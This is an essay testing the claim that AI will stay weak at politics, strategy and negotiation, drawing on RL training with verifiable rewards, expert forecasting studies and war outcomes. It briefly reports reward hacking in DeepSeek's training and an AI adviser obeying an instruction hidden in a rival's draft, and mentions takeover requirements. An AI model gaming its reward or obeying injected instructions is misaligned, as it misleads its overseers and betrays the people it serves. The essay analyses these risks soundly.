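# Do human experts also fail where AI is said to be limited? Politics, strategy and negotiation as tests of a proposed bound on AI

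## What the bound claims and how human failure could weaken it

The bound on AI is the claim that artificial intelligence will stay limited in fields such as politics, strategy and negotiation, even if it excels at software and mathematics. One reason its defenders give is that these fields are *unverifiable domains*, where nobody can tell quickly and reliably whether a decision was good. The other is that most of them are also *adversarial domains*, where other people gain from your failure and change their behaviour in response to yours.

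The claim matters for safety because many imagined AI catastrophes depend on the AI succeeding in these fields. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give examples of what a takeover might require: founding companies to raise money, running successful political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories without detection. An AI that was bad at politics and long-range planning would struggle with all of these.

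The objection to this reassurance is that human experts also perform poorly in politics, strategy and negotiation, so the bound offers less safety than it seems to. A general has no obvious advantage over a machine if both misread the enemy. Whether the objection works depends on why anyone expects a bound, and the reason lies in how developers train current systems.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

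Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. In one common form, the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant in which the reward comes instead from an automatic check, such as a test that a program passes or fails.

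*ReSyn* (2026) describes one round of the process. The training software draws a question, and the model writes several candidate solutions. A checker scores each solution 1 or 0. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the solutions that scored 1 more probable and the others less probable, and draws another question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its settings for a run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a rule-based checker compared the final answer with the known one or ran the program against test cases. The algorithm then set each attempt against the others on the same question:

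$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", determines the direction and size of the attempt's effect on the model. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right (ignoring DeepSeek's additional reward for correct layout). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, it gets about +3.9, which means a right answer has more effect when it is rare. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a model that already guesses right some of the time. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, makes the same point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

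It also needs many attempts. DeepSeek trained its model on more than five million automatically scored attempts over 10,400 steps, and the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that this kind of practice requires an environment that can be reset, a great many attempts, and an automatic way to reward each one. He expects AI to progress rapidly on tasks that meet these conditions, perhaps past the best experts, and lists "strategic" tasks among those where it lags.

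DeepSeek ran into the limit on general requests, where no rule could settle what a good answer was, so it fell back on learned models of human preference. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without giving better answers. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves large-scale training on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

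### Why a strategy teaches so little

A mathematician who writes a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, finds out almost at once whether every step follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checking, unit tests for code, and wins and losses in games among the domains that allow verifiable rewards.

A company that decides to sell at a loss to gain market share gets only one result, years later, and that result also reflects everything else that happened to the company in the meantime. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept its prices up. The problem is worse in foreign policy. If a state gives way three years after its neighbours impose sanctions, the sanctions may have worked, or a new leader may have wanted a settlement anyway, and nobody can rerun those three years without the sanctions to find out.

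Barak and Edelman distinguish engineers and architects, whose work others can judge on its own merits, from leaders of companies and countries, who choose strategies that nobody can assess with confidence before they are carried out. Even in hindsight, success can be hard to tell from failure, as they illustrate with the record of Jack Welch, the long-time head of General Electric.

The essay also gives a reason why long tasks provide little signal for reinforcement learning. Suppose that the reward arrives only after $H$ steps and that each step has an independent chance $p$ of leading to a dead end. A run then reaches the reward with probability $(1-p)^H$. If $p$ is 5%, about 60 runs in 100 reach a reward ten steps away, but fewer than one in 100 reach a reward a hundred steps away. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which no government can do. The essay's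 remark that reinforcement learning has had little success outside games is now out of date, but the point about resets does not depend on it.

The line between checkable and uncheckable work is blurred, though, and developers are trying to extend what can be checked. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that can only find faults, so failing one is evidence of an error, but passing one shows only that it found none. Many checks in politics are like this. For example, a campaign plan is bad if it misses the filing deadline, but it may still lose if it meets it. Other developers train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judging model applies one by one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training on rubrics written by experts produced gains that carried over to unfamiliar tasks. According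 to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), the difficulty for such methods is that an open-ended request has many valid answers, each of which may satisfy it only in part.

Rubrics should help most where quality can be judged from the work itself. A rubric can reward a strategy paper for considering how rivals will respond, but scoring the paper against those criteria doesn't establish whether the rivals will respond that way.

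### What an opponent adds

Difficulty of checking and the presence of an opponent are separate properties, and a field can have either without the other.

| Example | How anyone checks it | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | By machine, at once | None |
| Chess | By the result, at the end of the game | A player who wants you to lose |
| Long-range social policy, such as a reform of early schooling | By its effects over decades, with no view of the alternative | None directly: people may fight the reform's adoption, but nobody profits when children fail to learn |
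| Diplomacy | By events over years, which historians may still dispute | Other governments |

Chess is evidence against the idea that opponents alone will hold AI back. It is as adversarial as any field, yet the best human players stand no chance against software on an ordinary laptop. AlphaZero, one of the strongest programs, learned by playing against itself, so it practised against an adapting opponent from the start. This works because chess has fixed rules and an indisputable result. In diplomacy, a developer would have to simulate the other government and would have no quick way to check whether the simulation was accurate.

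Political forecasts do not fit the table neatly. "Will this government fall before June?" has a clear answer, but it may not come until June. This delay limits how much practice a forecaster can get, though the answer is still certain when it comes. A decision based on the forecast remains hard to check, because knowing that the government fell does not settle whether backing its rivals was wise.

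Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, brought both properties into a talk she gave in Berkeley in October 2025. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, asks why AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look equally hard to people, and why this might last. Some tasks are easy to verify and some are not. Business strategy is one of her hard cases, and so is arranging a child's summer camps, which takes no great intellect but for which it is difficult to write a reward. Settings also differ in how adversarial they are. A scientific team can use AI with nobody trying to make it fail, whereas a military user has an enemy with every incentive to do so. (Her other reasons are that much of the context of a job is hard to put into text, and that some work is physical.)

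Her evidence about adversaries concerns attacks on the AI system itself, such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the system will read. Being open to such attacks is a narrower weakness than being worse at politics, strategy or negotiation. If a negotiator loses because an AI adviser followed an instruction hidden in the other side's draft, the cause is a security flaw that might be fixed.

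Toner thinks that AI is probably improving in many of these areas, and she doesn't rule out any of them. In her view, AI's abilities could remain uneven even as it eventually beats people at most or all things and causes great disruption before then. Her talk therefore supports a claim about the order and speed in which abilities arrive, but not a claim that AI has a permanent limit.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wider problem of how other people respond. Developers train and test AI against fixed targets, and a benchmark "is not an adaptive counterparty" because it stays the same however the system behaves. In the standard mathematics of sequential decisions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ does not depend on the agent's policy $\pi$, its general way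 of acting. Once people, institutions and other algorithms observe the policy and adjust to it, the probability does depend on the policy, and $P$ becomes $P_\pi$. The harder a system exploits a pattern from the past, the faster others make the pattern obsolete. The paper argues that better prediction only partly solves this, because a large deployment creates situations with no precedent and because people also react to the predictions.

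This explains well why test scores may not carry over to politics, but it adds less to the bound than it might seem to. The paper is about whether such systems would cooperate, and it sets aside thresholds of capability. Little of the argument is specific to machines. A party strategist who wins with one message can also expect rivals to copy or counter it by the next election. Trivedi and colleagues also observe that developers can change an AI system in days, while an organisation may need months to change. That would favour the AI in a contest where each side keeps adapting to the other.

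### Three versions of the bound

People who believe in a bound can mean different things by it. The mildest version is that AI will learn slowly in these domains, and the arguments of Karpathy and Toner support that much. A stronger version is that AI will stay below human experts. The lack of feedback is not enough to show this, because the experts lack it too. Anyone defending this version has to name a source of skill that people have and AI cannot get, perhaps long personal relationships or knowledge that nobody has written down.

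The remaining version of the bound is that neither humans nor machines can get far. Barak and Edelman come close to it when they argue that extra information-processing ability brings diminishing returns over long horizons, because large social systems become unpredictable. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar point about forecasting and persuasion, where they think people already perform near the limit.

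Human failure affects each version of the bound differently. If AI merely learns slowly, it may still match experts who perform poorly. If the claim is that AI will stay below the experts, their poor record means that AI could match them even if the prediction is only slightly wrong. If nobody can get far, human failure is evidence for the bound, but the reassurance is then that AI cannot pull far ahead of people, rather than that it will lag behind them.

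AI and human experts could both do badly in these domains without doing equally badly, though a simpler version of the objection often assumes otherwise. "Badly" here means well short of an ideal performer, and two performers can both fall well short of the ideal with a wide gap between them. Suppose that guessing gets 50 of 100 yes-or-no political questions right, an AI gets 52 and experts get 60. Everyone has done badly, but the experts are still ahead. In a direct contest, that gap matters more than the distance from the ideal, since somebody wins an election however poorly both sides campaign.

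Experts and AI may also fail for different reasons. An expert may be overconfident in a way that a machine could avoid, and a machine may follow a hidden instruction that no diplomat would obey. If experts perform as poorly as the objection assumes, a defender of the bound must compare AI with people, not just show that it falls short of some ideal.

That comparison should start by scoring the experts, because they may fail at some tasks and not others. The next step is to find out why they fail. Missing feedback would handicap AI too, human bias would leave AI room to do better, and pure chance would leave little for anyone to gain. Comparing AI with the same experts on the same tasks is informative only after these two steps. The last step is to establish how well an AI would have to perform to cause a catastrophe. A limit that humans share offers real protection if the AI would have to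 beat capable people who adapt and have tools of their own, but very little if it would only have to match the professionals who now do the work.

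## Scoring experts who predict politics

Nobody can score an expert who says that a government will "probably" survive the year, because the word fits either outcome. Researchers therefore ask experts for a probability and compare it with what happens. One forecast shows little about an expert's judgment. If a campaign manager gives her candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, she may have misjudged the race or had bad luck. Over a hundred such forecasts, luck mostly evens out, and about seventy of the candidates should win if her probabilities are accurate.

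### How the scoring works

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose an expert gives 90% to each of ten events, and six of them happen. Each of the six adds $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$, and each of the four misses adds $(0-0.9)^2 = 0.81$:

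$$\frac{6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81}{10} = 0.33$$

Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who says 60% every time scores 0.24. The expert favored the correct outcome more often than not but still did worse than both, because nearly all of her score comes from four confident mistakes.

A forecaster can have poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. An expert who gives every event a 90% chance, when only 60% of them happen, is poorly calibrated and shows no discrimination. If she had said 60% each time, her calibration would be perfect, but she would still show no discrimination.

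Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, set out the standard formula that connects these ideas:

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) - D + C$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is the share of all the events that happened. The calibration error $C$ compares each probability the forecaster used with the share of events given that probability that happened. It is the average of the squared gaps, weighted by how often the forecaster used each probability. The discrimination term $D$ is the same weighted average, but of the squared gaps between those shares and $\bar{o}$. For the ten events above, $\bar{o}$ is 0.6, so the first term is 0.24 for any forecaster.

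| Forecasts for the same ten events | $C$ | $D$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four happen), 40% for the other five (two happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100% for the first five, 0% for the other five | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The last two forecasters know the same amount, since both picked the same five events as the likelier ones. But the one who forecast with certainty would have scored better by giving all ten events a 50% chance.

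The first term in the formula depends on the events, not the forecaster, so it is risky to compare scores from different sets of questions. If one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without any insight.

### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the usual question offered three outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed.

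Published accounts give different sizes for the study. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* gives 28,000 predictions. A review on the Iowa City Public Library's page for *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. The three-outcome format would explain the difference, because experts gave three probabilities per question, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450, close to the smaller count.

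Tetlock's best-known comparison was with chance, which he pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts. The chimp gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better. According to the New Yorker's review of the book, quoted by Isegoria, the experts did worse than the chimp "on the first scale", which was calibration. Nobody can beat the chimp on that scale. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so its one-in-three forecasts come true one time in three, which is perfect calibration. Any advantage the experts had must therefore have come from discrimination.

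The experts' confident forecasts were often wrong. According to the review on the library's page, about 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not.

Expertise helped up to a point. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists did about as well as "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their own field. Both groups did better than undergraduates, who did worse than chance. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that more knowledge stops improving forecasts at roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Years of experience made no difference beyond that, and the forecasters who appeared most in the media tended to be more overconfident.

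The average expert did slightly worse than even the crudest statistical rule, which predicted that whatever had been happening would continue. Experts overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than the dilettantes. More elaborate statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, beat every group of people by a wide margin.

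This is good evidence for the objection from human failure, at least for unaided forecasts. A rule that required no understanding of politics had already matched the experts, so a machine would not need great political insight to do the same on these questions.

The average combines experts with two styles of thinking, which Tetlock called "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything, whereas foxes draw on many theories, notice exceptions and hedge. The hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing. The foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the "more of the same" rule as well, though not by much. Neither political ideology nor access to classified information separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. Hedgehogs were notably weak at long-range forecasts in their own speciality, which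 suggests that deep knowledge could even make forecasts worse.

The two groups also reacted differently to being wrong. Tetlock had asked experts how likely an event was if their view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then fixes how far they should move. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory, which gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it 20%. If the event fails to happen, her confidence in the theory should fall to

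$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

After an incorrect forecast, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a fox's confidence would drop to about 50%, and a hedgehog's only to about 64%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%. Hedgehogs therefore learned readily from success but very little from failure, and a person who does that will grow more confident over a career whether or not their theory is any good.

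Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probabilities of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some participants whether Canada would break up, and had them divide the question into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58 across participants and 2.09 among foxes, because a person who can imagine many paths to an outcome finds all of them plausible. When the foxes then adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

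### Whether the questions were fair

The economist Bryan Caplan accepted Tetlock's data but objected to his choice of questions. On Econlib (2005), he points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy, which Tetlock's appendix calls "dumb questions". An expert asked whether France will still hold elections in five years would say yes with near certainty, and would score far better than a guesser who gives even odds. Excluding all such questions leaves only those on which experts disagree with one another.

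In a later Econlib post (2007), Caplan calls the questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The answer options also helped random guessing. A question about economic growth offered three bands on either side of a plausible figure, so a random guess could never be absurd. Caplan also thinks Tetlock did too little to stop people from using the results against expertise in general, given how badly the undergraduates did.

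Caplan is right that "barely better than chance" reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as the skill of the experts. Anyone could widen or narrow the gap between experts and chance by choosing easier or harder questions. His objection has less force against the comparisons with dilettantes and statistical rules, because they faced the same questions as the specialists, and a rule that predicts no change would also do very well on questions with obvious answers. Besides, rivals in politics mostly compete over matters that are still in doubt. The economist Robin Hanson commented on Caplan's first post that the idea was a good hypothesis that somebody should test.

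Tetlock spent a chapter of the book on the experts' excuses for wrong forecasts. They said that a forecast had nearly come true, that it was wrong only about the date, or that it was "the right mistake", because exaggerating a danger is safer than ignoring it. He rescored the forecasts to give credit for difficult questions, bold predictions that came true and near misses, but the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes unless he made the allowances implausibly large. He also noticed that experts who claimed near misses for themselves almost never granted them to their rivals.

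The argument continued in a 2010 symposium in the journal *Critical Review*, to which Tetlock contributed "Second thoughts about expert political judgment", according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock refer a later defender of hedgehogs to the book and that symposium, where each of his arguments had already been discussed.

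The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who contributed *Judging Judgment* (2010) to the symposium, agreed that researchers should test forecasting tools against both experts and rival models, but argued that some models had already passed such tests on difficult political events. If he is right, poor expert forecasts do not show that politics is unpredictable.

Tetlock later stressed the limits of his result. In Cato Unbound, he and Gardner warn against citing it to support "populist know-nothingism". They also note that the experts worked alone and relied on their own judgement, which is "hardly the ideal forecasting method", and say that nobody knows how much better people could become. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock described the chimp as a baseline "that some people can't beat".

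### Officials and intelligence analysts

Tetlock's experts answered a questionnaire with little at stake. People who work inside governments might do better, because lives can depend on their judgement and they have spent years in the institutions concerned. The two largest studies of such people reached opposite conclusions.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries that were NATO allies or partners. They were attending four defence colleges, which surveyed them as part of their courses between 2015 and 2023. Each person read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about the present, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were about the future, for example that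 Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time, slightly worse than the invented expert did on her ten events. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement was true. Friedman links this tendency to exaggerated threats and to wars that both sides expect to win.

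Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The officials were good at rating true statements as likelier than false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of them. They were more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study of the 2010s, and about as overconfident as members of the public whom Friedman and two colleagues had recruited online for the same survey.

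Friedman also gave a random group of officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from stating less certainty. The effect is large for two minutes of reading, although 0.274 is still worse than the score they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

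Mandel and Barnes found almost the reverse in Canada. They went through about six years of real reports from a strategic intelligence unit and scored 1,514 forecasts to which its analysts had attached numbers. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074:

$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

The first term is the same as in the ten-event example, so someone who knew only how often such events happened could have scored 0.240. The analysts removed about three quarters of that through discrimination. They were also too cautious, since events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, whereas experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

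Mandel and Barnes had to leave out forecasts whose outcomes were unclear and forecasts that used vague words such as "could". Omitting vague forecasts can make a record look better than it is if the forecasters used that wording to avoid being proved wrong, so they added each group back in turn, with partial or fifty-fifty scores. The results, 0.090 and 0.097, were still far better than Friedman's.

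Part of the difference probably comes from how the two groups worked. Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, and he presents his results as a measure of intuition, not of finished analysis. The Canadian analysts were writing for senior policymakers. Forecasts are also an analyst's main product, while a colonel or a diplomat can succeed in many other ways. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts share a professional norm of being informative without overstating.

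However, time and care do not guarantee good calibration. Friedman cites two studies of American intelligence judgements. One found that early estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident, though later ones improved. The other found poor calibration overall, with too much confidence on some subjects and too little on others.

Caution also cannot explain the Canadian analysts' discrimination, meaning how well they separated events that happened from events that did not. An analyst who lowers all her 90% forecasts to 80% changes her calibration, but she still rates the same events as most likely. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the Canadian forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. A gap that large must come from better knowledge or easier questions.

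The choice of questions is the more likely reason for much of the difference between the analysts' results and those of Tetlock's experts. Tetlock chose questions on which experts disagreed, while the analysts forecast whatever their reports required. They forecast, for example, that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war within six months. Many newspaper readers could have made that forecast with equal confidence.

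Mandel and Barnes anticipated this explanation. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which they could score, and again found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts did as well on the key judgements of their reports as on the rest, so easy forecasts on minor points do not account for the result. But even the key judgements answer questions that the intelligence service decided it could answer. Measuring how much skill the analysts added would require comparing their forecasts with those of informed outsiders or a simple statistical rule on the same questions.

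So political forecasting has no single "expert level" to compare AI against. A system that outperforms Friedman's officials on a quick survey may still do much worse than a team of analysts who have weeks to write a report.

### Predicting what opponents will decide

Many of the questions in these studies, such as those on economic growth or military spending, involve no direct opponent. In *The Ombudsman* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested predictions about conflicts, in which each side's decision depends on what it expects from the other. They collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight real conflicts. Participants read a description of the situation and predicted what the parties would decide. One case was a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, disguised so that nobody would recognise it, and another was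 a dispute between football players and their management.

INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the experts were right 32% of the time and the undergraduates 29%, while guessing would have given 28%. With 106 forecasts, chance alone could move the experts' figure by about nine percentage points either way. The experts may therefore have had a modest advantage over guessing or none, but the result rules out a large one on these cases. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, and the experts had only a written summary, which is much less than a diplomat who had dealt with both governments for years would know.

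A different method, reported in *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), did far better. Groups of novices played the opposing sides in nine conflicts and interacted until they reached a decision, which matched the real one 60% of the time. Green and Armstrong recommend this method instead of asking each forecaster to imagine being in the other side's position.

The likely reason is that a person who thinks through a conflict alone has to guess each reply, and then the reply to that reply, whereas role-players learn the replies by making them. If novices can get 60% of such decisions right, the outcomes were not simply random, and the experts missed something that other people could find. Developers cannot easily check a simulated government against a real one, but the role-players had no such check either, and their simulations were still informative. However, all of these figures come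 from Green and Armstrong's own experiments, which measured whether a prediction matched one past decision, not whether the forecaster could beat a live opponent.

### Predicting an event and bringing it about

Forecasting is only part of what people in politics do. Mandel and Barnes compare intelligence analysts with doctors. A doctor may be overconfident about a patient's chances, but the patient will not mind as long as the treatment works. Analysts only forecast and do not set policy or intervene, so their work, unlike a doctor's or a minister's, can be judged fairly by their forecasts.

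Suppose a party's chief whip thinks a bill has a 40% chance of passing. She spends the week trading favours, and it passes. Her forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36. A journalist who did nothing to influence the vote, but said 90% because the whip usually gets her way, gets a much better score of 0.01. Effective action can even make a good forecast look bad, as when a government prevents a coup because it heeded a warning.

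Scoring the action itself is much harder, as Tetlock explains in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book. Admirers of President Kennedy think he handled the Cuban missile crisis with great skill, some critics think he took reckless risks and got lucky, and others think he conceded too much. As with sanctions, nobody can rerun the events to settle the disagreement. Tetlock chose to score predictions partly to avoid this problem.

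Some traits that harm a forecaster may help a politician. Hedgehogs defended their style as decisive, tough in negotiation and steady under pressure, and a few said they spoke to influence events rather than describe them. Tetlock found that this motive did not explain who forecast badly. A confident speaker who is wrong about the odds may still win people over, but his study did not measure whether hedgehogs got their way more often.

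Gardner and Tetlock describe how a forecast could affect its own outcome during the Egyptian uprising of 2011. People in Cairo were deciding whether to join a protest that would be dangerous if few came and much safer if many did, so each person's choice depended on how many others they expected to come. An organiser who convinced them that the crowd would be huge made a huge crowd more likely. A careful analyst abroad might have forecast the turnout more accurately than the organiser did without increasing it.

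## Scoring strategists in war, seizures of power and business

Success rates can be a misleading measure of skill for generals, plotters and chief executives, because in a contest somebody has to lose. If two evenly matched strategists face each other repeatedly, each fails half the time, whether both are excellent or both are poor.

### What a win rate leaves out

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, player A's expected score against player B is

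$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Two grandmasters with ratings of 2,800 can each expect to score 50% against the other, and so can two beginners with ratings of 800. Against a club player at 1,600, one of those grandmasters would expect to score 99.9%. Against a program at 3,600 on the same scale, he would expect about 1%. Nobody could have worked out either figure from his 50% score against his equal.

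Losing to an opponent is a relative failure. It is an absolute failure only if the loser also played badly, judged by what a skilled player could have done in the same position. In chess, a program can find the loser's mistakes afterwards, but nobody has such a program for wars or mergers. The objection from human failure depends on absolute failure, because if grandmasters lose only because they play other grandmasters, a mediocre newcomer will still lose to all of them.

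A second difficulty is that people attempt what they think will work. Suppose a hundred colonels would each like to overthrow their government. Ten of them command troops near the capital and have a 70% chance of success, while the other ninety have a 5% chance. If only the ten act, about seven succeed, a rate of 70%. If all hundred acted, eleven or twelve would succeed. The colonels are equally skilled in both cases, and the rate is higher in the first only because the ninety with poor odds didn't try.

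Selection can also lower a success rate. A government that faces certain defeat will often give way without fighting, so many of an attacker's easiest victories never become wars. A leader who otherwise expects to lose everything may also sensibly gamble on a slim chance.

### How often states win the wars they start

Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55% of them. The rate fell steeply over time. (The first two rows below follow by subtraction from the totals they give.)

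| Period | Wars | Share won by the side that started the war |
|---|---|---|
| 1815 to 1899 | 32 | Just over 70% |
| 1900 to 1944 | 24 | About half |
| 1945 to 1991 | 23 | 33% |

The last row covers only 23 wars, so chance alone could move that figure by almost twenty percentage points either way. But a fall from over 70% to a third is probably too large to be due to chance.

Lindley and Schildkraut treat these figures as a measure of bad judgment. They assume that states start wars intending to win, so a state that loses a war it started must have miscalculated or misperceived something. Attackers now win less often but start wars about as often as before, so Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has increased.

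They consider the objection that some attackers were just unlucky, and answer that luck should favour attackers and defenders equally and that there is no reason for attackers' luck to have worsened over two centuries. This supports the trend well, but it gives weaker support for treating each loss as an error. A government that correctly estimates its chances at 60% will still lose four such wars in ten on average. To show that a government miscalculated, a researcher would need the estimate it made before the war. Tetlock had such estimates from his experts.

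Another reply is that a state may start a war without expecting to win. Many historians think that President Sadat of Egypt knew he could not defeat Israel militarily in 1973 but hoped that the war would bring enough international pressure to recover lost territory. Lindley and Schildkraut answer that Sadat would still have preferred an outright victory, but that preference does not show that he expected one.

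The difference matters because a long shot can be worth taking. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a government, fighting costs 20 whether it wins or loses, and staying at peace is worth nothing either way. If $p$ is its chance of winning, the expected gain from attacking is

$$100p - 20$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 20%. A government that reasoned like this, and estimated $p$ perfectly, could lose most of its wars. The prize need not be land or money, either. Lebow (2010), in *Why Nations Fight*, argues that states have often gone to war for standing, meaning their rank in the eyes of others.

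Lindley and Schildkraut cite work by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, who found that more wars now end in draws. Attackers' low win rate since 1945 therefore does not mean that defenders won the other two thirds.

Initiators' win rates also depend on which wars are counted. Lindley and Schildkraut cite an earlier study by Wang and Ray of 105 great-power wars since 1495, in which initiators won 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% of the wars in successive centuries. In the last period, roughly the twentieth century, initiators won only 43% of the wars in the wider set. Great powers are often stronger than the states they attack, which may explain the gap. Anyone who saw only Wang and Ray's figures would conclude that initiators had become better at choosing their wars since the 1500s.

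Some governments seem to choose their wars better than others. Reiter and Stam tested two explanations for the success of democracies, using all wars between states from 1816 to 1982. One is that democracies fight more effectively, which should help them whether they attack or defend. The other is that their leaders choose wars more carefully because voters will punish a defeat, which should give an advantage only to democracies that attack. Democratic attackers were significantly more likely to win, so the results are not pure chance. Democracies under attack also did better than other states, though by less, so both explanations may be partly right.

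A country's past wins and losses affect how often it starts wars, and so which wars are counted. The psychologist Nevin (1996) examined wars from 1495 to 1990 and found that nations started more wars after a run of wins and fewer after a run of losses. They also waited longer after a defeat, although losers had a high probability of starting another war 20 to 24 years later. The states that attack most often are therefore partly those that have won before, which should raise the overall win rate.

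Attackers have won only a third of their wars since 1945, which looks worse given that they choose whether to fight and usually when. An attacker who chose wars at random against equal opponents would win about half of those that produced a winner. The lower rate suggests that many attackers were too optimistic, unless it is explained by draws or by stakes large enough to justify fighting at poor odds. Optimism is the more believable explanation because Friedman's survey, using a different method, also found that officials were too optimistic.

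### Whether anyone can control the outcome of a war

Lindley and Schildkraut began their project because of a disagreement between two political scientists. Stephen Van Evera attributed most wars to miscalculation, while Richard Betts of Columbia University thought that states usually fight because the stakes are worth a war. Betts still has serious doubts about what strategists can achieve once a state has decided to fight. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), he defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends, sets out ten arguments that no such plan can work reliably, and replies to each.

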